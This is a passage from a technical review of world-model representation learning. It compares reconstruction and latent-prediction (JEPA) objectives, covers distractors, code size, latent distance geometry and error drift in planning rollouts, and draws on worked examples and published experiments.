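Natural images offer a more realistic test of the claim about variance. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error keeps the directions in which images vary most, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether those directions are useful for recognising objects. They projected TinyImagenet images onto the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance. A classifier trained on these projections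 reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the bottom directions, which explain only 20% of the variance, reached 55%.

An autoencoder with enough capacity eventually learns both sets of directions, but it learns the bottom ones last. It learns low-variance directions more slowly, and variance falls steeply across the directions of natural images. Balestriero and LeCun offer this as a reason why image models trained by reconstruction need to train for so long, and why their codes keep improving after the reconstructions look good.

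Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can learn very different codes. One study trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, one with reconstruction loss alone and the other with an added classification loss. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Higher accuracy is expected with the added loss, since it used the class labels, but the reconstruction error did not reflect the difference.

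These tests concern classification, and their results apply to control only where the images have similar properties. On datasets without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification needed much the same directions, even with a code a fifth the size of the input. Push-T resembles those datasets because its table never changes. Nearly all the pixel variance comes from the dot and the block, so a reconstruction loss mainly trains the code to describe them. The larger risk is that a very small code might describe the block in detail but place the dot poorly, because the block covers more pixels.

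Changing the reconstruction task can also change what the code keeps. Masked autoencoders fill in hidden parts of an image, and the same linear theory shows that masking can make the code more suitable for classification. The best size for the hidden patches varied between datasets, and most masks were harmful on images already suited to reconstruction. In the linear case, adding Gaussian noise to the input provably makes no difference.

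### How depth strengthens the preference for predictable features

The worked example compares the best codes under each loss, but training may stop before it reaches them. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) solve the training dynamics of linear encoders with L layers. The input x and target y can be two successive frames. One model predicts y itself, so its loss is the generative loss. The other predicts the code of y, with a stop-gradient on that code and no variance penalty.

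Each feature has a covariance λ between one frame and the next, and a regression coefficient ρ, which is λ divided by the feature's variance. For a feature with constant variance, ρ is the step-to-step correlation. Let w be the strength with which the encoder passes the feature on. Under their assumptions, w changes at the rate

- latent prediction: dw/dt = λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³
- generative loss: dw/dt = λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

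Setting each rate to zero gives the final strength, which is ρ^L for latent prediction and ρ^(L/(L+1)) for the generative loss. With five layers, latent prediction gives a feature with ρ = 0.95 a strength of 0.77 and one with ρ = 0.5 a strength of only 0.03. The generative loss gives them strengths of 0.96 and 0.56. A deep encoder trained by latent prediction therefore almost erases features with lower ρ, which the generative loss only weakens.

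The losses also differ in which features they learn first. Both learn strongly covarying features early, because learning time depends mainly on λ. Under latent prediction, learning time also depends on ρ, and this effect grows with depth. For two features with the same λ and a starting strength of 0.00001, the formula of Littwin and colleagues gives a learning time about 14% longer for ρ = 0.5 than for ρ = 0.95 in a five-layer encoder, but only about 0.5% longer in a two-layer encoder. In a simulation where the features with the largest λ had the smallest ρ, the two losses learned the features in opposite orders, so encoders stopped halfway through training could have learned mostly different features.

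The equations require specially chosen starting weights and features that do not interact. Simulations with ordinary random weights behaved similarly, but features in camera images probably do interact. Littwin and colleagues also point out that the preference may make JEPAs vulnerable to spurious or slow features.

### How strong the distraction has to be

Reconstruction is not always the worse choice, even when some of the variation is irrelevant. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use still images and linear models to work out when each approach discards the irrelevant variation. Training uses randomly altered copies of each image, called augmentations. The reconstruction model is trained to rebuild the original image from an altered copy. The joint-embedding model learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar codes, while a constraint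 keeps the numbers in the code uncorrelated and fixes their variance at 1.

The changes have two parts. One is general noise, with variance θ. The other imitates the irrelevant variation in the data, and its size relative to the real variation is α. With one useful feature of variance s and one irrelevant feature of variance g, their conditions for discarding the irrelevant feature, given unlimited data, reduce to

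- reconstruction: α² > g(s + θ)/s² − θ/g − 1
- joint embedding: α² > θ/s − θ/g

The threshold for reconstruction rises in proportion to g once g is large, while the threshold for joint embedding never exceeds θ/s. The two are equal when g = s. Reconstruction therefore needs less imitation noise than joint embedding when the irrelevant feature varies less than the useful one, and more when it varies more. With the variances from the worked example (s = 1 and g = 9) and θ = 0.1, reconstruction needs imitation noise about three times as large as the real noise (α above 2.98), while joint embedding needs it to be only about a third as large (α above 0.30).

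More data does not remove either requirement. Given enough examples, a classifier trained with labels can learn to ignore irrelevant variation, because it sees many versions of the noise with the same label. Without labels, a model can learn what to ignore only from the augmentations.

In video, successive frames can serve as the altered copies. Flicker takes a new value in every frame, so comparing frames shows that it is irrelevant, but the comparison can't show this for a fixed background, which stays the same. This is only an analogy, because Van Assel and colleagues did not study prediction over time, though it is consistent with LeWorldModel's behaviour when each episode had its own photograph.

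Their tests on deep networks used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, which they corrupted by pixelation, Gaussian noise or blur. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. BYOL used a different type of network from the other two, so DINO provides the cleaner comparison with the masked autoencoder.

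### A signal in components five to eight

Potapov and colleagues first obtained a result that seemed to count strongly against reconstruction, then traced most of it to the size of the code. In their linear system, the four-number hidden state rotates steadily, shrinks a little at each step and receives small random pushes. A distractor consists of four more numbers, each equal to 0.9 times its previous value plus fresh noise. A factor σ sets how strongly the distractor affects the 20 observed numbers. Each model compresses the observation into a code of four numbers. The score is the share of the hidden state's variation that a linear probe explains.

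As σ rose, a variational autoencoder's score fell almost to zero, while a JEPA's stayed high. Potapov and colleagues distrusted such an extreme result and noticed that the comparison was uneven, because the JEPA had to predict the next step while the autoencoder saw one observation at a time. When they gave the autoencoder the same kind of predictor and a generative loss, its score no longer fell to zero, but it was still only about 10–20%.

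They then tried an untrained encoder, a random projection of the 20 numbers onto four. It scored better than both autoencoders, so training on reconstruction was moving the encoder away from the hidden state. When they froze the random encoder to train a predictor, and then froze the predictor to train the encoder, the score came close to the JEPA's without any decoder. They say the evidence at this point could have justified blaming the reconstruction loss.

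The PCA results suggest a different explanation, which is that the autoencoder's code was too small. The first four principal components scored about as badly as the autoencoder, but when the distractor was strong, components five to eight contained the hidden state and scored higher than the JEPA. The distractor has four dimensions, so once it varies more than the signal, it fills the first four components and the signal moves to the next four. A four-number code then has no room for the signal, but an eight-number code could have kept both.

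The formulas from the worked example also suggest why adding prediction helped so little. The distractor's correlation of 0.9 makes 81% of its variance predictable, so a strong distractor is worth keeping under the generative loss too. Potapov and colleagues propose that predictable components behave like signal and unpredictable ones like noise, but their distractor is fairly predictable. By the same reasoning, latent prediction should favour the hidden state only if more than 81% of its variance is predictable.

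Their remedy was a *gated autoencoder*, whose code has more than four numbers, all used for reconstruction. A trainable gate selects four of them for the predictor, and the loss is the sum of the reconstruction and prediction errors. The distractor can then occupy part of the code without displacing the signal. This model was stable across noise levels and matched or beat the JEPA and all the other autoencoders.

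The comparison shows that a model trained with a reconstruction loss can still capture the signal, at least in a linear system. It is weak evidence that gated autoencoders are better in general, because the gate had to select exactly four numbers, the true size of the hidden state, and that size is not given when the input comes from a camera. Potapov and colleagues also warn that scores varied considerably between runs. They add that a correct generative model could in principle have used four numbers for the signal and left the distractor to the reconstruction error, but they consider this hard to achieve in practice.

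### Code size and planning

If room in the code matters this much, a designer might simply make the code as large as possible. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, argue that this has a price when data are limited. For each action a, they take the table of how often each observation x leads to each next observation x⁺, and divide every entry by the square root of the product of the two observations' own probabilities:

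M(x, x⁺) = P(x, x⁺ | a) / √(P(x) P(x⁺ | a))

They train with the latent prediction loss plus a term that pushes the codes of unrelated observations towards right angles. With codes of fixed length, minimising this loss amounts to approximating M by a table of rank k, where k is the number of entries in the code. The smallest possible error is the sum of the squared singular values of M beyond the k largest.

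Each singular value is the correlation between some function of the current observation and some function of the next one. In the worked example with Gaussian variables, the singular values are 1 (for a constant), 0.95, 0.95² and so on, and the flicker contributes nothing. Each feature added to a larger code is therefore less predictable than the last and contributes less. The error from having a finite number of recordings grows with the code size k, because the networks have more outputs to estimate.

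Cui and colleagues prove that the two errors together set an upper limit on planning regret, which is how far the chosen plan's probability of reaching the goal falls short of the best plan's. This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps in the plan. Planning should then work best with a medium-sized code. They treat pixel prediction as the extreme case, where the code loses no information but the error from limited data is largest. These are comparisons of upper limits, so a model with a higher limit does not necessarily plan worse.

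The first experiment uses a point that the agent accelerates in two dimensions. The observation mixes features of the point's position and velocity with irrelevant features and random noise. One model predicts the code three steps ahead, and the other decodes its predicted code and compares the result with the observation three steps ahead. The two succeeded about equally often on short, easy tasks. As the noise level and the number of planning decisions increased, the success rate of the model without a decoder fell less. The gap was largest on tasks that took about 25 decisions.

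The experiment shows that requiring a model to reconstruct unpredictable numbers can hurt planning, but it does not show how latent prediction copes with noisier sensors. The noise level is the weight of the noise in the reconstruction loss, not the amount of noise in the observations. Raising it makes training harder for the model with a decoder and leaves the other model's loss unchanged, so the model without a decoder was bound to be robust to it. The planners also differed, since one compared codes with the code of the goal and the other compared predicted observations with the goal observation.

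In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues enlarged the code of DINO-WM on Push-T by joining outputs from two layers of its frozen encoder. Using layers 3 and 12 raised success from 64.0% to 77.3% at a horizon of 25 steps. Using layer 12 twice, which gives a code of the same size with no new information, raised it only to 68.0%, so the gain from a larger code depends on what the extra numbers contain. At 75 steps, the best combination, layers 6 and 12, reached 14.0%, against 6.7% for layer 12 alone.

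### When rewards also train the encoder

Many agents combine a reconstruction or latent prediction loss with learning from rewards, and this can change which loss works better. In *When does self-prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analyse linear models trained with and without reward learning. They conclude that latent prediction helps as an auxiliary loss, trained alongside an estimate of future rewards, whereas reconstruction can give more useful features when it is the only loss. Their experiments with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

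The division makes sense given the signal that latent prediction dropped. Learning from rewards pushes the encoder to keep a relevant feature even if it is unpredictable, and latent prediction can then add information about how the situation will develop. Without rewards, reconstruction is less likely to discard something that later turns out to matter, provided the code has room for it.

An auxiliary loss is not reliably helpful, though. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent whose critic, the network that estimates future rewards, consists of an encoder φ and a small output layer. Besides the critic's own loss, the encoder trains on

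|f(φ(o, a)) − φ(o′, a′)|²

where f is a predictor and a′ is the agent's next action. This term was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* suggests that it helps to retain information when the rewards are uninformative.

### Reconstructing only what matters

Rewards can also make reconstruction selective. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, built on Dreamer, that has two latent models. Each model generates an image, and a learned mask combines the two images into a single reconstruction. The first model also has to predict the reward, while a further loss penalises the second for holding information about the reward. The second model can then represent distracting pixels, and the policy uses only the first. This keeps distractions out of the policy's latent code,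 but the agent still has to learn to reconstruct them.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. The reward may include an additive term that depends only on something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. No action changes that term, so the policy can ignore the weather even though it affects the reward. But in Pendharkar's experiment, the reward depends on the action and the signal bit together. The bit's effect cannot be split off as a separate term, so the bit has to stay in the part of the code that the policy uses, and a method that discards everything uncontrollable would lose it.

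Iso-Dream (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses an action loss to help separate controllable from uncontrollable movement, but keeps both. It predicts the uncontrollable movement ahead of time and gives the prediction to the policy. This is useful in traffic, where the agent has to avoid other cars that do not respond to its steering.

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach, using segmentation masks to mark the pixels of chosen objects and training the agent to reconstruct only those objects. A large background then no longer takes up capacity in the code that a small object needs. However, the designer has to know which objects matter, and the reconstruction loss no longer trains the code to retain objects outside the masks, as ordinary reconstruction would.

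Other methods drop reconstruction and shape the distances between codes instead. A *bisimulation* distance between two situations is zero if they lead to the same rewards now and later, whatever they look like. Pendharkar describes a 2020 method that trains codes to match this distance and handles irrelevant distractions better than reconstruction does, and a 2026 method that applies the idea to JEPAs. In the experiment with the random bit, the theoretical bisimulation distance between the bit's two values was 1, so a code that matched it would have kept them apart. Latent prediction hardly separated them. The distance between its average codes for the two values, relative to the spread of the codes, was 0.105, compared with about 2.0 for reconstruction. This comparison comes from a single training run, but it agrees with the probe results from the other runs.

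## Why an accurate decoder does not make a latent space fit for planning

A reconstruction loss requires different images to have different codes, but it does not set the distances between those codes, which bisimulation methods do train. The Push-T planner depends on those distances and never decodes anything, so it may choose the wrong action even if a decoder can reconstruct every image perfectly from its code.

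### Four positions in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. It can step left, step right or stay where it is. The encoder gives each position a one-number code, but two of the codes are swapped.

| Position | Code | Distance to the code of position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The decoder swaps the two codes back and draws every position correctly. The predictor can learn the same table, so that a step right from code 2 leads to code 1. The reconstruction, generative and latent prediction losses are then all zero.

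Suppose the robot starts at position 0 and heads for position 3 with a planner that looks one step ahead. Stepping right reduces the latent distance from 3 to 1, so the robot moves to position 1. From there, a step right would raise the distance to 2 and a step left would raise it to 3, so the robot stays at position 1, two steps short of the goal.

Looking two steps ahead solves this corridor, because moving right twice brings the distance to zero. A longer corridor with more scrambled codes needs a longer search. In general, a planner that looks H steps ahead gets stuck wherever no position within H steps has a code closer to the goal's than the current position's code is.

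The same trick works for any one-to-one map T on the codes. The encoder applies T to its output, the decoder undoes T before drawing, and the predictor undoes T, predicts as before and applies T again. Every decoded picture stays the same, so the reconstruction and generative losses don't change. Multiplying the arm's numbers by a hundred was a mild case. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which makes a swap between neighbouring positions unlikely in practice, but smoothness only weakly constrains the distances between codes of images that differ a lot.

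Decoding the predicted codes and comparing the images would not generally help. If a dot moves over a plain background, the squared pixel distance between two images is the same whenever the dots don't overlap, however far apart they are. The planner would therefore give the same score to ending near the goal and ending on the far side of the room.

### A wall between similar images

Even a code that equals the robot's true position can mislead the planner. For example, two corridors of ten positions each might run side by side, separated by a wall and joined only at the far end. The robot stands at the near end of one, and its goal is the near end of the other. The images of the start and the goal are almost identical, since the robot's position differs by one place, but the route takes 19 steps. Every step along the first corridor increases the straight-line distance to the goal, and the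 return trip along the second only brings the robot closer than it started on the last step. A planner that looks fewer than 19 steps ahead finds no plan that ends closer to the goal than the start.

The code here describes each image exactly, so there is no reconstruction error to reduce. The number of steps between two images depends on the available actions, so it can't be measured by comparing single images.

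Two-Room has such a wall. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) tested LeWorldModel there on problems with controlled distances between start and goal and a limit of 50 actions. The planner succeeded in 1.7% of cases. In one example with a distant goal, it stopped near the wall instead of going through the door.

### Average error and the ranking of actions

In 2020, Lambert and colleagues named a more general problem *objective mismatch*. Training reduces the average error of a model's predictions, but planning requires the model to rank actions correctly. Suppose two plans would end at distances 1.0 and 1.2 from the goal. A model that estimates 1.15 and 1.05 has an average error of 0.15 but ranks the worse plan first, while a model that estimates 6.0 and 6.2 has an average error of 5 but ranks the plans correctly.

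Training and planning also involve different futures. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) notes that training usually averages errors over recorded futures, while a planner compares the futures of many actions from the same starting point, and most of those futures were never recorded.

Lambert and colleagues found the mismatch in models trained by likelihood or reconstruction, so a loss on observations does not remove it. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, looked for the same mismatch in a JEPA. They fitted a probe to read physical quantities, such as the block's position, from the codes of real images. They then froze the probe and applied it to predicted codes to measure the one-step prediction error in physical terms. They trained a released LeWorldModel for five more epochs on Push-T in three separate runs,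 and tested planning after each epoch.

| Further epochs | One-step error (thousandths) | Planning success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7 |

Error fell and success rose in the first epoch. Over the 15 checkpoints from epochs one to five, the correlation between the two was −0.010. Including the starting model changes it to −0.88, but only because of the first epoch's improvement.

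A success rate near 95% leaves little room for improvement, so Cheung and He also separately tested problems where the block started in a part of the table that the recordings rarely covered. Success on those began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%, although the one-step error kept falling. This is a good reason not to choose between similar checkpoints by one-step error. It is weaker evidence that accuracy no longer matters, because the error varied by only about 15% across the 15 checkpoints and, by their estimate, a single evaluation can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points. One-step error also doesn't measure how errors accumulate over several steps.

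In Two-Room, further training cut the one-step error by 93%, but planning success fell by 0.7 points, well within the noise. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks whose weights are stored at low precision. Compressing more of PLDM's weights raised its five-step prediction error 4.2-fold, while success stayed at 67%. In another JEPA, two kinds of artificial error of almost the same size led to success rates 5.7 points apart, so the form of the errors mattered as well as their size.

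Making the state easier to read did not help planning in Cheung and He's experiments either. They added a loss that trained a small network to recover the physical state from encoded images, in effect a decoder for the state. In all three environments, planning success was indistinguishable from that of ordinary further training. *Supervise What Decides Success* reports significant gains on four manipulation tasks from a similar loss, but applies it to predicted codes as well and only to the quantities that define success. It also explains that such gains aren't guaranteed, because the loss improves what a readout can recover from the code but doesn't determine how much a difference in those quantities changes the latent distance.

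### Models that predict only rewards and values

One response to objective mismatch is to train the model only on what the choice depends on. Grimm and colleagues worked this out in 2020 as the principle of *value equivalence*, the property that MuZero aims for. Take a policy and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The one-step estimate for a state is the expected value of

r + γ v(s′)

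where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on the future. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same estimates as the environment for all of them.

Suppose that reaching position 3 in the corridor earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Positions 0, 1 and 2 then have optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A network can easily compute these values from the codes 0, 2 and 1. At position 1, stepping right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and staying is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot steps right. The swapped codes do no harm because the planner now compares values instead of codes.

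A value-equivalent code may no longer be sufficient when the task changes. If a lamp in the corridor has no effect on the reward, the code can leave it out. If a later task then rewards the robot only while the lamp is lit, learning a new value function on the old code won't be enough, and the encoder has to be retrained on images. Hu (2026) raises this objection to MuZero in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, arguing that its training ties the representation to a reward. A reconstruction loss would at least penalise leaving out the lamp, in proportion to the number of pixels it occupies.

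If a model must give correct estimates for more policies and value functions, it will remain useful under more changes of task, but fewer models will meet the requirement. Grimm and colleagues showed that, in the limit, only a complete model of the environment does.

In *VPFlow* (2026), agents that learned to reach goals from recordings had lower prediction error but planned worse when trained to predict the next code than when trained to predict values. This result partly reflects collapse, however. On a cube task with camera images, the latent prediction loss fell almost to zero and the agent never reached its goal, because nothing in the architecture prevented it from giving every image the same code.

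### Good probes and poor plans in Two-Room

LeWorldModel has a safeguard, and its Two-Room code contains the dot's position, yet it planned worse than PLDM. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) gives LeWorldModel's original success rate as about 87%, compared with 97–100% for the other methods. How accurately a linear probe reads the position from the codes does not explain this ranking. Maes and colleagues found that DINO-WM also planned better than LeWorldModel, even though the probe was much less accurate on DINO-WM's codes, with a correlation of 0.824.

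The gap between 87% and 97% may not be robust. Singh retrained LeWorldModel and reached 94%. The released weights reached 84% with goals 25 steps away but only 14% with goals 100 steps away, even with three times as many actions allowed. This drop is much larger than the gap between methods, and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, also by Singh, traces the drop to the latent distance.

Singh encoded pairs of positions and compared their latent distance with their distance in the arena. A linear probe on the same codes explained 99.2% of the variation in position. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart. Beyond that it hardly changed, and past about 120 units it fell slightly, so moving away from the goal could improve the planner's score. The codes of two distant positions are about as far apart as two independent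 draws from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions, which lie about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart.

Singh then changed the planner's cost function but kept the same encoder and predictor. One replacement measured the distance between positions that a linear probe decoded from the codes. The other used a small network trained, without access to positions, to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. With goals 100 steps away, the success rates were as follows.

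| Cost | Singh's model (%) | Released LeWorldModel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88 | 70 |
| Estimated number of steps | 98 | 34 |

The first model probably improved from 88% to 98% because the learned cost accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the estimated number of steps was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, but the squared latent distance was 4% lower. On the released model, the learned cost did worse than decoded positions. Singh attributes this to the released predictor's codes straying further from those of real images, which makes a nonlinear network unreliable sooner than a linear probe.

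The experiment shows that what these models lacked was a usable distance, since neither network changed. Singh also claims that, across four models, long-distance success rose as one-step accuracy fell, but the reported figures don't support this. One-step errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 went with success rates of 26%, 14% and 80%, and the fourth model has no error figure.

Other papers find the same flattening more widely. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports it in Two-Room for DINO-WM as well as LeWorldModel, so SIGReg can't be the only cause. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) tested whether latent distance distinguishes progress towards the goal from movement away from it. It nearly always did close to the goal, but at ten blocks of actions away it did no better than chance in every environment except a cube task. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*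 (2026) compared five pretrained encoders, including one trained by pixel reconstruction, and found that a model could guide planning only if the target lay close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

The search can fail too. *IMWM* (2026) gave a planner exact dynamics but kept its latent cost and its limited number of samples. Success barely improved, and on one task it decreased. *IMWM* attributes this to the search, but an experiment that leaves the cost unchanged can't by itself rule out the cost as a cause. In Two-Room, the evidence points to the cost. When *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the latent distance with a learned value, most planners solved nearly every problem with a 25-step horizon, despite very different search rules.

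### When latent prediction recovers the true state

A theorem offers some hope that latent prediction can produce well-spaced codes by itself. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that a JEPA with a Gaussian penalty recovers the true state up to a rotation, with no decoder. Their conditions are strict:

- The state z consists of N independent numbers, each with a standard Gaussian distribution.
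- At every step, z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise.
- The code also has N numbers, and it follows a standard Gaussian distribution exactly.
- The code minimises the average squared distance between successive codes. For this minimum to be within reach, the image has to reveal the whole state.

With the variance of the code fixed, bringing successive codes closer together is the same as making them more strongly correlated. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose correlations from one step to the next are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. Every bit of variance in a nonlinear part therefore lowers the correlation. The best code is purely linear in the state, and the Gaussian constraint turns the linear map into a rotation Q, possibly with a reflection. Since

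‖Qz − Qz_g‖ = ‖z − z_g‖

the latent distance to a goal equals the true distance. This rules out the corridor's swapped codes, which reconstruction can't do. In such worlds, then, a loss on observations is not the only way to tie a code to the state.

Klindt and colleagues' uniqueness result covers all worlds with independent state variables, additive noise and a distribution that doesn't change over time. If every optimal code with uncorrelated, unit-variance numbers is linear in the state of such a world, the state must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a single state variable keeps its values in order but stretches some intervals more than others.

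The guarantee weakens gradually when training doesn't reach the minimum loss. If the loss is δ above the minimum and the code's covariance is exact, the squared error is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.12 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.76 at ρ = 0.99, so it is looser for worlds that change slowly.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of Reacher, whose state is two joint angles. When they sampled the angles as the theorem assumes, with ρ = 0.99, the match between code and angles reached an R² of 0.95. On recordings of a trained agent, R² never exceeded 0.5. Those recordings violate several of the theorem's conditions at once, so the test doesn't show which violation matters most.

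The theorem doesn't cover Two-Room either. The wall makes horizontal movement depend on vertical position, and LeWorldModel's code has far more dimensions than the state. The encoder can fill the extra dimensions only with nonlinear functions of position, which may be why latent distances level off so early. Even perfect recovery of position would give the straight-line distance, which ignores the wall.

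The theorem's "optimal latent planning" result is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only costs that a rotation leaves unchanged. It covers the distance to a goal if the same encoder encodes the goal, but not a cost that depends only on the block's position, because a rotation can mix the block's position with the arm's.

### From a rotated state to single variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) aims to undo the rotation. Its example is a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one number in the code mixes the positions of both, changing that number changes both positions. A Gaussian distribution looks the same from every angle, so no test of the codes' distribution can find the right rotation.

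DSReg instead considers which observed variables each number in the code affects. Suppose position affects two observed variables and colour affects a third, giving three dependencies. Rotating the code by 45 degrees mixes position and colour in each number, so both numbers affect all three observed variables, giving six dependencies. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every state variable, up to order and sign, if the code is already correct up to a rotation, no two state variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and the effects of different state variables do not systematically cancel each other.

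The first condition, Structural Diversity, is weaker than those in earlier theorems of this kind, but it can still fail in simple images. For example, if the observed variables are the pixels of Two-Room, the dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates affect the same pixels. The method trains no decoder, but it must estimate how observations change with the code, so it still relies on the observations to identify the variables. Because a rotation doesn't alter distances, DSReg wouldn't change the ranking of a planner that uses plain squared distance. It helps with tasks that treat some variables differently from others.

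Actions can also separate the variables. In *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), Liu, Huang and Shi prove that a JEPA recovers each variable, up to order and a separate invertible transformation, if different actions change the transitions in sufficiently different ways. With d variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 suitable actions at every state. Push-T would not satisfy this, because no action affects the block unless the arm is touching it. The theorem also does not guarantee useful distances, because the transformations can change the spacing along each variable.

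### Training the distances directly

Since the proofs cover so few environments, several methods add a loss on distances or directions. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, require similar actions to move the code in similar directions. Writing Δz_t for the change in the code during action a_t, they add to LeWorldModel's objective the average, over pairs of nearby steps, of

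[cos(Δz_t, Δz_s) − cos(a_t, a_s)]²

In the corridor, three steps right change the swapped codes by +2, −1 and +2. The first two actions are identical, so their cosine is 1, but the changes they produce point in opposite directions, so the cosine of the changes is −1. This pair therefore has a penalty of 4. The codes 0, 1, 2, 3 have no penalty. The codes 0, 1, 10, 11 also have none, because cosine doesn't depend on the length of the changes.

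Fu and Ning show that, for linear dynamics, each action adds a fixed shift to the ideal code, equally large in every direction. The planner's cost is then equally steep in all the directions that actions can reach, so the planner needs fewer random samples to find a good plan. They compared their loss with temporal straightening, an earlier method that penalises turns between successive changes in the code. The success rates below are for the cross-entropy method with 128 candidates per round.

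| Environment | LeWorldModel (%) | With temporal straightening (%) | With control-geometry straightening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| OGBench-Cube | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Two-Room | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Reacher | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

The gain is clearest on Two-Room, but the differences on Push-T and Reacher are within the variation between runs. Reacher doesn't fit the method's assumption, because the same action moves the fingertip in different directions depending on the arm's pose. The action alone explained none of the fingertip's movement, but the action and the current state together explained 98%. Walls also break the assumption, because an action that normally moves the dot has no effect when a wall blocks the way.

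Hu's method, Sense, learns distances from which states follow which. The distance from code x to code y is

d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

so only the numbers that increase count. From (0, 0) to (1, −3) the distance is 1, and in the other direction it is 3. Sense trains the encoder with a contrastive loss based on this distance, in which the right match for each image is a randomly chosen later image from the same recording. The predictor then learns from the codes of the frozen encoder.

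States that often follow x end up close to it. If no trajectory returns from y to x, as when a cup has tipped over, training increases the distance from y to x. The planner adds the distances in both directions, so a plan that tips the cup gets a poor score even though nobody has labelled tipping as bad. Like other contrastive losses, this one needs no separate safeguard against collapse.

In Two-Room, Hu reports success in 100% of trials, against 91% for LeWorldModel. The harder tests used 32-by-32-pixel images. In one, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff. For goals 40 steps away, Sense failed in 1% of trials and three other methods failed in 41–76%. LeWorldModel still failed in 42% of trials when given exact predictions, which again suggests that the problem is the distance measure and not the predictor.

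Adding the distances in the two directions gives an ordinary symmetric distance, so Hu also trained a version with a symmetric distance from the start. In the trials with the most distant goals, this version ended 33% by tipping the cup, while Sense ended none that way. Direction therefore matters during training, even though it cancels out in the planner's score.

Control-geometry straightening corrects the order of codes that lie along a path, as in the corridor, while Sense can also place two similar images far apart when a wall separates them. Sense depends more on the recordings because it measures how often one state followed another under the policy that collected them. Like ordinary contrastive losses, it could also match images by their backgrounds if each episode had its own, but Hu's environments have no such backgrounds.

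*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) avoids that shortcut by matching latent distances to differences in selected parts of the task's state, and keeps the planner's ordinary distance to the goal. But someone must choose those parts in advance, and the distances suit a new task only as well as that choice does.

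## How predicted latents drift from observations over many steps

A latent distance that ranks encoded images correctly can still mislead a planner, because the planner applies that distance to predicted latents. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner scores the fifth latent of a rollout, and more distant goals need longer rollouts. After the first step, every prediction starts from an earlier prediction and carries over its errors.

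### How errors build up

Let z_k be the code of the real image after k actions, and ẑ_k the rollout's prediction of that code. The rollout starts from an encoded image, so ẑ₀ = z₀. The drift after k steps is e_k = ‖ẑ_k − z_k‖.

Suppose that the predictor misses by at most ε when it starts from the correct code:

‖f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖ ≤ ε

Suppose also that it stretches the difference between two codes by at most a factor L:

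‖f(ẑ_k, a_k) − f(z_k, a_k)‖ ≤ L‖ẑ_k − z_k‖

The triangle inequality combines the two:

e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + ε

Starting from zero drift, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing k such terms gives

e_k ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε when L is 1. The table shows this limit for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
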